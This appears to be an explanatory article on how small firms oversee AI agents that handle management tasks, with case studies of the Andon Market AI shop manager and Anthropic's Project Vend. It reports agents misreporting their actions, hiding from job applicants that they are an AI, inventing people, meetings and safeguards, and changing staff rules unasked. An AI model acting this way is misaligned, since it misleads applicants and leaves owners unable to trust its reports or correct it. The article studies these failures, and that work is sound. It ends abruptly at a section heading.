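# Oversight and accountability when small organizations delegate management to AI agents

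## What it means to hand management to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that an organization has given a goal, stored notes, and tools such as an email account or a payment card. It then takes a series of actions without anyone telling it each step. Some small firms, shops and associations now use agents for management functions, which are tasks that direct people, money or dealings with outsiders, such as hiring, rostering, appraisal, purchasing and handling complaints. The agent acts in the name of the owner, the person or small group that controls the organization (in an association, the board).

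Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents*, which retells a New York Times report, describes how Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer, gradually delegated work to AI agents. He first let them handle client intake, routine enquiries and the sorting of financial documents. Later they ranked his emails by urgency, drafted preliminary case summaries and sometimes asked clients questions without his immediate involvement. They did hours of administrative work in minutes, faster than he could follow, and his own job shifted from doing the tasks to checking the results. His case shows how delegation can grow in small steps, without the owner ever deciding to hand over management, but he is only one satisfied user, and his experience doesn't show how well such arrangements usually go.

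### How an agent works

At the centre is a language model, a program that its developers trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it only writes. An ordinary program runs around it, usually one that a vendor supplies (the company that sells the agent or the software it runs in), and this program turns writing into action:

1. It assembles a text from the standing instructions, the goal, a list of available tools, any relevant stored notes and the latest events, such as a new email.
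2. The model processes this text and writes a next step, often a request to use a tool: send this message, change that shift.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and writes another step. The loop runs until the model writes that the task is finished, or until a preset limit or a person stops it.

A model's context window, which serves as its working memory, holds a limited amount of text, and a few months of a shop's correspondence may not fit. When the window fills, the program drops or condenses older material, and an instruction the owner gave early on can be lost. To carry information from one week to the next, the agent writes facts to a file, and the program feeds them back in later. Working for the shop does not normally change the model itself.

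Rostering shows how much delegating to an AI agent differs from using software that follows fixed rules. Suppose the owner of a shop with six employees uses a conventional rostering program. She enters her rules: two people on weekdays, three on Saturdays, nobody above 38 hours, Mia never on Tuesdays. The program looks for a roster that satisfies every rule, so she can trace each shift to a rule she entered. If no such roster exists, the program reports an error and waits.

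An agent instead gets a goal, such as keeping the shop staffed next week within the wage budget. On Friday night Tom emails that he is ill. The agent checks the roster and writes to Mia, who replies that she can come if she leaves at three. It then moves a colleague's start time to cover the gap and sends everyone the new plan. No rule covered any of this, which is why an owner would want an agent. The agent also stores a note that Tom cancels Saturdays at short notice. Three weeks later, the model builds the next roster from text that includes this note, and Tom gets fewer Saturday hours and less pay. The owner gave no such instruction and may not know that the note exists. An action log, which records what the agent saw, decided and did, would let her find the note if she thought to look.

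### Direction, evaluation and discipline

Researchers who study work call what happened to Tom algorithmic management, which is the use of software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers, with or without a human manager in between. The three verbs come from Richard Edwards, who in 1979 described how employers obtain the behaviour they want by specifying the work, reviewing how people perform it, and punishing or rewarding them. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed the research on algorithms in workplaces and found two ways employers use them to do each, which they call the "6 Rs".

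| Function | Means | How employers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recommending | A telecommunications firm's software advised salespeople how to sell and to whom |
| Direct | Restricting | Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the ride |
| Evaluate | Recording | Warehouse scanners logged lateness and searches in the wrong bin, and a persistently low score alerted a manager |
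| Evaluate | Rating | A company merged ratings from managers, peers and clients into one score, and high scorers got better access to projects |
| Discipline | Replacing | Ride platforms cut off drivers whose passenger ratings fell too low |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Software gave rewards in real time for approved behaviour, sometimes in the form of a game |

The scheme fits the roster case fairly well. The agent recorded Tom's absence, rated him in a note and disciplined him by reducing his earnings, all in a task the owner thought involved only direction. Someone who delegates rostering to an agent with a memory has probably delegated some appraisal and discipline too.

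Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can be more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than the assembly line or the company rulebook. The opacity has three sources: companies keep their systems secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and machine learning produces patterns that even specialists struggle to interpret. In the cases they reviewed, the systems were opaque mostly to workers. A shop owner who subscribes to an agent is in much the same position as her staff. She may never see the vendor's instructions to the model, she has no technical training, and the model's inner workings are hard for anyone to interpret.

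Such systems can still be useful. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to rank incoming messages. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid, and the new ranking helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 to 39 seconds. At the telecommunications firm, by contrast, the salespeople could not see what the recommendations were based on and only pretended to follow them. The employer eventually fired many of them.

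The review predates today's agents, and many of its examples are platforms or large companies. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, adds that researchers have mostly treated algorithmic management as a struggle between management control and worker resistance, with no other parties involved, and have only begun to study conventional firms. That criticism is somewhat relevant to a six-person shop, where the owner works beside her staff and the vendor, a third party, determines much of what the software can do.

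### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is the ability to know what the agent is doing and to stop, correct or reverse it in time. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear its legal and financial consequences. Writers often combine the two. For example, *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) treats oversight as one part of algorithmic accountability, along with transparency and explainability. It is safer for an owner to consider them separately, because either can exist without the other.

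If the agent sends out an unlawful roster while the owner is asleep, she is accountable for it even though she had no oversight at that moment. A person can also have oversight without being accountable. A vendor's technician, for example, may be able to watch the agent and switch it off but have no duty to the shop's employees under the contract, and a shift leader with the password is in a similar position.

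A person can check an AI agent's decisions before or after it acts on them. Under approval before action, a person must agree to each action the agent proposes, which takes the owner's time on every decision. Under review after action, a person later checks all or some of what the agent did. This saves time but works only for actions the owner can still undo, so it suits a draft rota better than a dismissal or a bank transfer. Either kind of oversight can become a formality, so lawyers speak of meaningful human involvement, which requires a reviewer with the authority, information and time to reach a different decision. Even such a reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

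### Who answers in law

Software is not a legal person. It cannot own property, owe a debt or appear as a defendant, so the law attributes what it does to the person or organization that uses it. If a shop's AI agent sends out a roster, the law treats the shop as having sent it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US common law on acting for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, which cannot be an agent in the legal sense even if it is marketed as one. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never created one.

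Attribution settles whose act it was. Whether the act was unlawful is a further question, and here two kinds of responsibility need separating.

An employer has two kinds of legal responsibility. The first is liability for someone else's actions. If an employee making deliveries drives carelessly and knocks down a cyclist, the employer usually has to pay, even if she chose and trained the driver with great care. The driver is liable too. The second kind consists of the employer's own duties, such as paying the wages due, keeping working hours within legal limits, providing a safe workplace and not discriminating. She may delegate the work of meeting these duties, but they remain hers, and she can breach them even if no one else has done anything wrong.

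Liability for another's act is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires a second person who committed the wrong. The employer's own duties apply without this difficulty. If Tom's absences stem from a disability, a tribunal would ask whether his employer treated him unlawfully when his hours fell, and the fact that software drew up the roster would not by itself be a defence. In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the owner took too little care in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. An owner who checked the agent's work and kept a record of doing so can use that record as evidence. Some newer statutes, including the EU's AI Act, also place duties on "deployers", organizations that use an AI system under their own authority, which can include small employers.

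### Why small size matters

In a large company, a supervisor makes a decision, a personnel department checks it, and a more senior manager hears any complaint. In a shop, the owner does all three jobs. If the agent cuts an employee's hours on the owner's behalf and he objects, he has to appeal to the owner, who may well rely on the agent's own summary. If she also lets the agent answer complaints, no one but the agent reviews the decision.

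She also has no lawyer or personnel officer to tell her what to check. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that, among British businesses that use AI, 56% of large ones have a formal written policy on it, compared with 8% of micro businesses (up to nine employees) and 3% of sole traders. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports an OECD survey of just over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in twelve countries. Lack of time for training was among the most common obstacles, at 38%. Only 13% regularly review which staff can get into their information systems, which is worrying if they plan to give an agent passwords. To fill gaps in their digital skills, 21% turn to generative AI. The respondents were all customers of online platforms, so they are probably more comfortable with software than the average small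 business.

A small organization accepts a vendor's standard terms, whereas a large customer can bargain over liability, access to logs or notice before the model changes. Some statutes exempt employers below a certain headcount, which reduces their duties but gives them no more control.

Finally, a small business has little money in reserve, so a mistaken bulk order or a lost employment case that a chain would absorb can close it. Errors are also harder to detect statistically, because an owner who hires twice a year makes too few decisions to reveal the kind of skewed pattern that a company could find across thousands of them.

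She does know Tom, though, and she could read every message the agent sent this week. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that larger businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how extensively they use AI and how many of their employees use it. The questions were new and the ONS treats the answers as early indications, but they fit the common-sense view that it is easier to know what is happening in a small workplace. A small business owner's difficulty is more in finding the time to look and knowing what would count as a mistake.

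### How many small firms delegate decisions

Many small firms now use AI of some kind, though the share is well below that of large firms. In the six months to May 2026, fewer than 20% of U.S. firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate among firms with fewer than 20 employees did not change significantly over that period. Official OECD figures (2026) show that 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large ones used AI in 2025. In Britain, ONS figures for June 2026 show use by 28% of businesses with up to nine employees and 49% of those with 250 or more. These estimates vary partly because survey questions differ, and rates are much higher when executives are asked about any AI technology anywhere in the firm.

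Most business use of AI is for help with writing, searching and marketing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of American firms using AI use it only to support people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

Actual delegation is rarer, and statisticians have only begun to count it. Besides the two surveys on policies and skills above, *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered it in interviews with 3,500 firms of at least five employees.

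| Survey | Fieldwork | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | February to May 2025 | Use of agentic AI | 7% of AI users |
| DSIT | February to May 2025 | No human input into or checking of AI output | 2% of AI users |
| UK government | October 2025 to January 2026 | Tools that make decisions without human involvement | 5% of AI users |
| Bianchini and colleagues | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Use of agentic AI | 3.6% of 1,240 responses |

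The shares are even smaller among all firms in each British survey. Only 16% of the firms that DSIT interviewed used AI, so roughly 1% used agents. In the later survey, 41% of businesses with digital data used AI, so about 2% used it for automatic decisions.

The measures are not directly comparable. A count of tools that decide without a person may include simple fixed-rule programs, and it would exclude agents that need approval for every step. Around three quarters of the responses behind the OECD figure came from Japan, and the paper also gives 3.6% as the share of firms in its most advanced category, which includes customized AI other than agents. All of the fieldwork on delegation is at least several months old, and products change monthly, so the true figures at the end of 2026 are probably higher. Still, small firms that only use software to draft letters seem to far outnumber those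 that have handed decisions to it.

The agents that Bianchini and colleagues found mostly managed bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. None of these surveys reports separately on agents that hire, roster or dismiss people, and the only evidence about them comes from individual cases such as Andon Market, a shop whose AI manager hired and dismissed staff.

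## An AI manager that hired and dismissed shop staff

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells books, candles, prints, games and its own branded merchandise. It opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. In mid-August, Andon Labs, the AI research startup behind the shop, announced that Luna had dismissed an employee for persistent lateness. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as saying this was "the first time (to our knowledge)" an AI boss had fired a person. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше звільнив людину* (2026) points out that delivery companies had already used algorithms to dismiss people, so the claim concerns large language models specifically.

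Almost everything public about the case comes from Andon Labs, through its own posts or interviews with its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund. The company tests AI agents in real businesses and benefits from press coverage. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool". But much of what the company has published makes Luna look bad, and Pirate Wires (2026) found a current employee who confirmed the dismissal. The outline of the story is probably right, though it is less certain that an AI "fired" anyone.

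### The lease, the budget and the employer

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, at $7,500 a month according to Observer, and told Luna to open a physical shop. SFist (2026) reported in April that the only conditions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Rent alone comes to $270,000 over the three years. If it came out of the budget and the shop sold nothing, the money would last little more than a year. Luna forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely, but they wanted to find out what an agent can and cannot handle. Fortune (2026) reported that Petersson later told an audience that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs. He counted the shop among the messier ones.

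Luna had internet access, a company credit card, an email account, a telephone line and the shop's security cameras. It used these to design the brand, choose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commission a mural and hire the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, which draws on a Business Insider report by Katherine Li. People did the physical work. To buy something, customers picked up a wired telephone in the shop and talked to Luna.

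*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, describes how the agent and its owners divided the work. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about matters such as orders, prices and staff schedules, most without human involvement. It turns to "the Board", presumably Andon Labs, when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is uncertain about strategy. This arrangement combines review after action with a rule for referring hard questions upward. Its weakness is that Luna decides when the rule applies. An employee's repeated lateness is neither a broken tool nor a question of strategy, so the arrangement did not require Luna to report it.

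Andon Labs, not Luna, employs everyone who works in the shop. The staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and the company says no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The Next Web credits this employment structure with "doing the safety work", which seems only partly right. The guaranteed pay is a safeguard, but any owner who put an agent in charge of her shop would remain the legal employer too. Unlike an owner who delegates because she is short of time, Andon Labs also had a team whose job was to watch the agent, and it didn't need the shop to make money.

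### Hiring by telephone

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, citing their lack of retail experience. According to Pirate Wires, it had hired three people by the time of the dismissal.

Luna did not always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI unless they asked. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and deter good ones. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarizes Andon Labs' account of the launch, also describes the agent leaving this out when disclosure seemed likely to hurt its chances of hiring.

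A language model's stated reason for its behaviour is also generated text and may not be the actual cause. Here, though, the reason fits the goal fairly well. Andon Labs had asked for a profitable shop, which needs staff, and some good applicants would have withdrawn if told that the manager was an AI. Applicants would want to know this because it could affect whether they take the job, and the more likely it is to change their mind, the more they lose when the employer leaves it out. An owner could have required disclosure with one sentence in the standing instructions, but only if she had foreseen that the agent might keep quiet.

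Some of Luna's hiring mistakes were easy to see. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently after having trouble with Yelp's location menu. Any owner who glanced at that booking would have stopped it, but she would find it much harder to spot a problem with a ten-minute interview that ended in an ordinary job offer. Andon Labs' later tests suggest that Luna usually hired leniently and that other models do too.

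### Rosters, leave and the camera

Luna's first rostering failure came almost immediately, though reports of it differ. SFist reported that Luna got the business ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. The Next Web reported that Luna lost the roster the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Either way, Luna filled the gap by asking people to give up free time without notice, which a shop cannot do often.

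Luna was otherwise a permissive manager. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article from The Decoder, an earlier Andon Labs report found that Luna and the agent running the company's Stockholm café together approved all 26 leave requests and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved shifts on seven consecutive days, for which California law may require premium pay. An employee who wants the hours will not complain to the owner, who still owes any extra wages.

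The agent was stricter about phone use. It can examine still images from a security camera in the shop, and during a quiet hour it found an employee using a phone. It then tightened the rules on phone use in the employee handbook. Petersson said the founders' reaction was that "it feels dystopian".

The same agent tightened the rules over a phone in an empty shop but let weeks of lateness pass. One plausible explanation is that the model responds to each new event, such as a camera image, but can detect a pattern of lateness only if something collects the separate occasions and compares them with a rule written weeks before. An agent that works this way will tend to overreact to single incidents and miss trends, which is a poor basis for appraising staff.

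The phone rule also changed working conditions for everyone in the shop, and Luna introduced it without being asked. A sensible owner would want to approve such a change first, since it affects people who have no say in it and would take her only a minute to read. She would have to read the handbook itself, because Luna's own summaries were not a safe substitute. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of incidents, records that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done in the shop.

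### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna wrote the handbook six days before it hired the employee it later recommended dismissing. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, nobody else was on duty and the shop opened 68 minutes late.

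According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. An owner who looked only at the formal record would have thought the employee was late for about a quarter of shifts, rather than about three quarters. The rule counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna, which wrote the rule, also chose which late arrivals to excuse.

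Six late arrivals should still have been enough for a warning if three of them fell within 30 days. But by then, according to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A later search found the text, so the file still existed, and the surrounding program had probably stopped including it in the model's input. Meanwhile, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the case, Luna told the employee not to worry too much about being late.

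Andon Labs' staff eventually stepped in. According to The Star, they asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the rule and proposed a mild response, though accounts differ on what it was. TechFeed reports a verbal caution, 凤凰网 a written warning, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* a formal warning.

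A staff member then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place and that one had included a written warning. With this information, Luna reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. A person told the employee about the dismissal, and Pirate Wires reports that Luna had recommended doing so in a conversation.

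The sources disagree about whether the employee had received proper warnings. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, follows Business Insider in reporting that Luna issued repeated warnings before it recommended dismissal. The Next Web adds that Luna arranged extra training over several months. The Star instead describes Luna as routinely forgiving lateness, and the earlier Andon Labs report counted no warnings for lateness. These versions could all be partly true. The warnings may have concerned the company card, come after the period the earlier report covered, or been friendly reminders that only some writers counted as warnings.

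The difference matters to the employee because the handbook promised a formal warning before dismissal. It matters less under Californian law, which presumes that an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. In Britain, an employee with enough service to claim unfair dismissal could cite the missing warning as evidence, and a message from the manager saying the lateness was nothing to worry about would be stronger evidence still. The owner would then need a dated copy of every warning and reassurance. Luna's first proposal suggests that it did not have that history available, even though it was supposed to be the manager.

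### Who made the decision

The decision was arguably Luna's. As far as the published accounts show, nobody told it to dismiss the employee, and it first gave a milder answer. It assembled the grounds for dismissal, some of which went beyond lateness, and the company followed its recommendation. Andon Labs wrote that it hadn't been sure current models would make such a decision, so it learned something from the outcome.

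The case against is stronger. Andon Labs raised the matter with a question that hinted at the answer, since managers seldom ask whether someone is "really the right fit" about an employee they mean to keep. When Luna proposed a warning, a human supplied a fact that made a warning look inadequate. The people who had raised the question then chose the harsher of two options. The employee would probably have stayed without their intervention, so it was necessary to the dismissal. Luna's involvement apparently was not necessary, since by Petersson's own account a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner.

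Luna acted more like an adviser who prepares the file than a manager who makes the decision. This distinction has little effect on legal responsibility, because Andon Labs was the employer and the dismissal was its act. But it affects whether the employee had a real human review, a question courts have had to settle for drivers on ride platforms. The reviewers here had the authority to refuse and knew things that Luna did not, while many reviewers lack one or both of these advantages.

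Their review was still flawed because they had steered the recommendation they then assessed, so Luna's agreement added little independent support to their view. A shop owner could easily do this without noticing. She might be annoyed with an employee, ask the agent whether he is right for the job, mention a few past incidents, and receive a well-organized list of reasons to dismiss him. The list would look like a neutral assessment but would mostly be her own opinion, better organized. She would learn more by asking for the strongest case for keeping him, or by having the agent set out the attendance record and the rule without a recommendation.

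Petersson also said that the lab would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical, and that it did not consider this dismissal to be either. That is a low standard for management, because it would allow decisions that are lawful and ethically tolerable but unwise or needlessly harsh.

Requiring the owner's approval for every disciplinary step would not have helped with the first failure. Luna proposed no formal step for a long time, so the owner would have seen an empty queue. A person can find such omissions only by checking the facts independently, for instance by comparing the times the shop opened with the roster once a week.

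### The same case in front of other models

Andon Labs then replayed the situation three times with each of seven AI models to see whether another model would have reached the same conclusion. It also ran 21 similar replays on hiring, based on a real vacancy. Luna was looking for a replacement, and one applicant's history contained several warning signs, including frequent job changes. TechFeed reports the results.

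| Situation | Replays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to dismiss the late employee | 21, from seven models | Four models recommended dismissal all three times; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
| The same question to GPT-4o, an older model | A later addition | Dismissal in 20% of runs |
| Whether to hire the applicant | 21 | All recommended hiring |
| The same, after a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | 21 | 18 wanted to check references first |
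| After a paid trial shift, with no referee reached | 21 | 17 still recommended hiring |

The more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. The Star also reports that the most advanced models agreed with Luna and that weaker ones hesitated. But each model was run only three times, and a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of recommending it in all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the exception. Its result is hard to interpret, and Andon Labs did not explain it.

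Petersson told reporters that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replays are weak evidence that models are becoming more ruthless. The employee had broken a written rule many times, and most human managers would have acted, so a model that recommends dismissal here may just be better at applying rules. To distinguish competence from ruthlessness, Andon Labs would have to replay a case in which dismissal would be wrong, such as one where the lateness came from a medical condition or from the agent's own mistakes in the roster. The evidence better supports Petersson's other remark, that the experiment did not show the AI to be more ruthless than a human boss.

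Andon Labs added GPT-4o after someone on the social network X predicted that it would not fire anyone. Critics had long described the model as sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its user. TechFeed notes that GPT-4o's reluctance to fire staff fits this reputation but does not prove a link. The fit is not obvious, because a sycophantic model might side with the employee or just as easily with a boss who hints that the employee should go.

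The replays presumably included the prompts from Andon Labs' staff. If so, they measured how models answer once somebody has asked the question, not whether a better model would have raised it unprompted. An owner has more use for the second finding, since the delay came from nobody asking.

The hiring results are more uniform and in some ways more troubling. Every run recommended the applicant, and the runs presented frequent job changes as broad experience. A reminder of the recent dismissal made most runs more careful, but only temporarily. In the real shop, Luna could not reach any of the listed referees, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one reference to check out before any offer. None did, so the applicant did not get the job.

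That condition worked where advice and reminders had not, because it left the agent no judgment to make. A small employer can write several such rules in an afternoon, such as no offer without a reference, no seventh consecutive shift, and no change to the handbook without her agreement. The rules are even more reliable when the software enforces them, so that the agent cannot send the offer until someone has ticked the box. A rule that exists only in a document may drop out of the agent's memory, as the handbook did.

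The replays also show why it matters which model Luna ran on, but the accounts conflict. SFist named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, as did The Next Web in August. The Star and TechFeed say Luna used Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. The OECD entry mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), from 2 December, shows a tablet on the shop counter with the words "Claude Fable 5.2". The simplest explanation is that Andon Labs upgraded the agent as new models came out and some reporters repeated an older name. Different models may also have handled different tasks.

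If that is right, at least three models have managed the staff of Andon Market in eight months, all under the name Luna. According to Andon Labs' own evidence, changing the model can change whether an employee keeps a job, even when the facts are the same. A vendor's product update may change the model without the owner knowing, so the owner's action log should record which model made each decision about staff.

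### The staff and the losses

The employees' opinions of Luna vary widely. The part-time worker who spoke to Pirate Wires described the work as "the easiest job I've ever had" and his manager as "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal hadn't unsettled him, and he said the colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* similarly reports that employees and Andon Labs call the AI bosses at the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café "kind, but sometimes dumb".

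Others found the arrangement repellent. Perrigo (2026) covered the dismissal for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* relays a description of working under Luna as "nauseating and disgusting". According to InternetUA, Felix Carson, one of the employees, said that the work was sickening but he needed a job, and that the industry shouldn't do something just because it has enough money to do it. A relaxed workplace would not resolve Carson's objection, which is to having a program as a manager at all. Comments from so few employees can't establish how most people would feel, but they suggest that an owner shouldn't take a lack of complaints for consent, particularly from people who need the wages.

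The worker at Pirate Wires was more concerned that Luna could not run the shop profitably. The shop did lose nearly $40,000 in its first five months, according to InternetUA, which relays TIME and attributes the loss to questionable business decisions. For example, Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on sale. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, so even a competent manager with few customers might have lost nearly as much. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites an SFGate report from September that found no customers there.

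John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, visited the shop in June and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to accept cash, a card or an online payment. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. The shop had no procedure for letting the employee take over when Luna stopped working, though a card reader and a page of instructions would have been enough to make the sale.

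The tablet in KQED's photograph also shows an unlabeled sum of $26,247.21. If that is what remains of the original $100,000, the shop has kept losing money since August, slightly faster than before.

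## Agents that run purchasing, prices and suppliers

Andon Labs had been testing shopkeeping agents for about a year when it opened Andon Market. The tests began with a small refrigerator in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Buying and selling are suitable for such tests because a bad purchase shows up in the accounts within weeks, while an unfair appraisal may never be discovered. The two companies changed the set-up partway through, and Anthropic published reports on both phases, so the office shop offers some evidence about which controls help.

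### A refrigerator in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first phase, about a month in spring 2025. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to make a profit selling goods from the refrigerator and some baskets, with an iPad for self-checkout. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also search the web and keep notes. Its email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

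Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could get it free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Its largest loss came after one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others joined in, because Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost.

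Customers also persuaded Claudius to give discounts and sometimes free items. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The announcement would have misled an owner into thinking the problem was solved. The plan existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could lose it like any other instruction.

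On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to send Anthropic's security team a string of emails. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with the security team that never took place, at which it learned that it was all an April Fool's joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or how it ended.

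The agent's notes were not an accurate record of those two days. The surrounding program therefore has to keep the action log, because it can record the messages and orders that actually went through.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) describes similar trouble at seven vending machines run by agents built on six models. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

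Some of the agents also claimed to have safeguards that did not exist, so an owner can't find out what safeguards she has by asking the agent. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, told the company's co-founder Axel Backlund that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and stop before payment, so a person had to place the order. The script did not exist, but when Backlund challenged the claim, the agent gave him a name for the script and a list of its inputs. Another agent, asked for the latest monthly safety inspection, made one up, with a date and a finding of no fire hazards.

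### Better tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes how the shop improved. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering anything. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so a person saw each one first.

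Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The sums were small. One celebratory message between the agents reports a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target, and a total of $2,649.20 so far that quarter.

Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, new prompts required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic. This probably works because a language model can produce a plausible price even without information about costs, and the research gives it a real figure to use. A small firm can copy this cheaply, and the owner doesn't have to be there when the customer asks.

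The other big change was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set Claudius sales targets and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so money that had been lost to discounts was now lost to refunds and credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours, which continued until the staff rewrote the prompts.

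Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent wrongly grants one discount request in ten, and a second, equally fallible agent reviews its decisions. If the second agent's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will miss a tenth of those errors, and only one request in a hundred will get a wrong discount. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it will approve every wrong discount, and the owner will pay for two agents and still lose money on one request in ten. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Buying the second agent from a different vendor may help, but perhaps not much, since Andon Labs found that all its agents were too eager to please, whichever model they ran on.

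A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, was more useful. It had its own job and did not have to judge Claudius's work, and many of its products made a decent profit.

None of this was a controlled experiment. The models, tools and prompts all changed during the same months, and customers were getting bored with pestering Claudius for deals. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were much more interested when Anthropic let them try the system. According to Futurism, the newsroom's kiosk also had a chief executive agent and started with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon financially ruined.

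### Onions and a security guard

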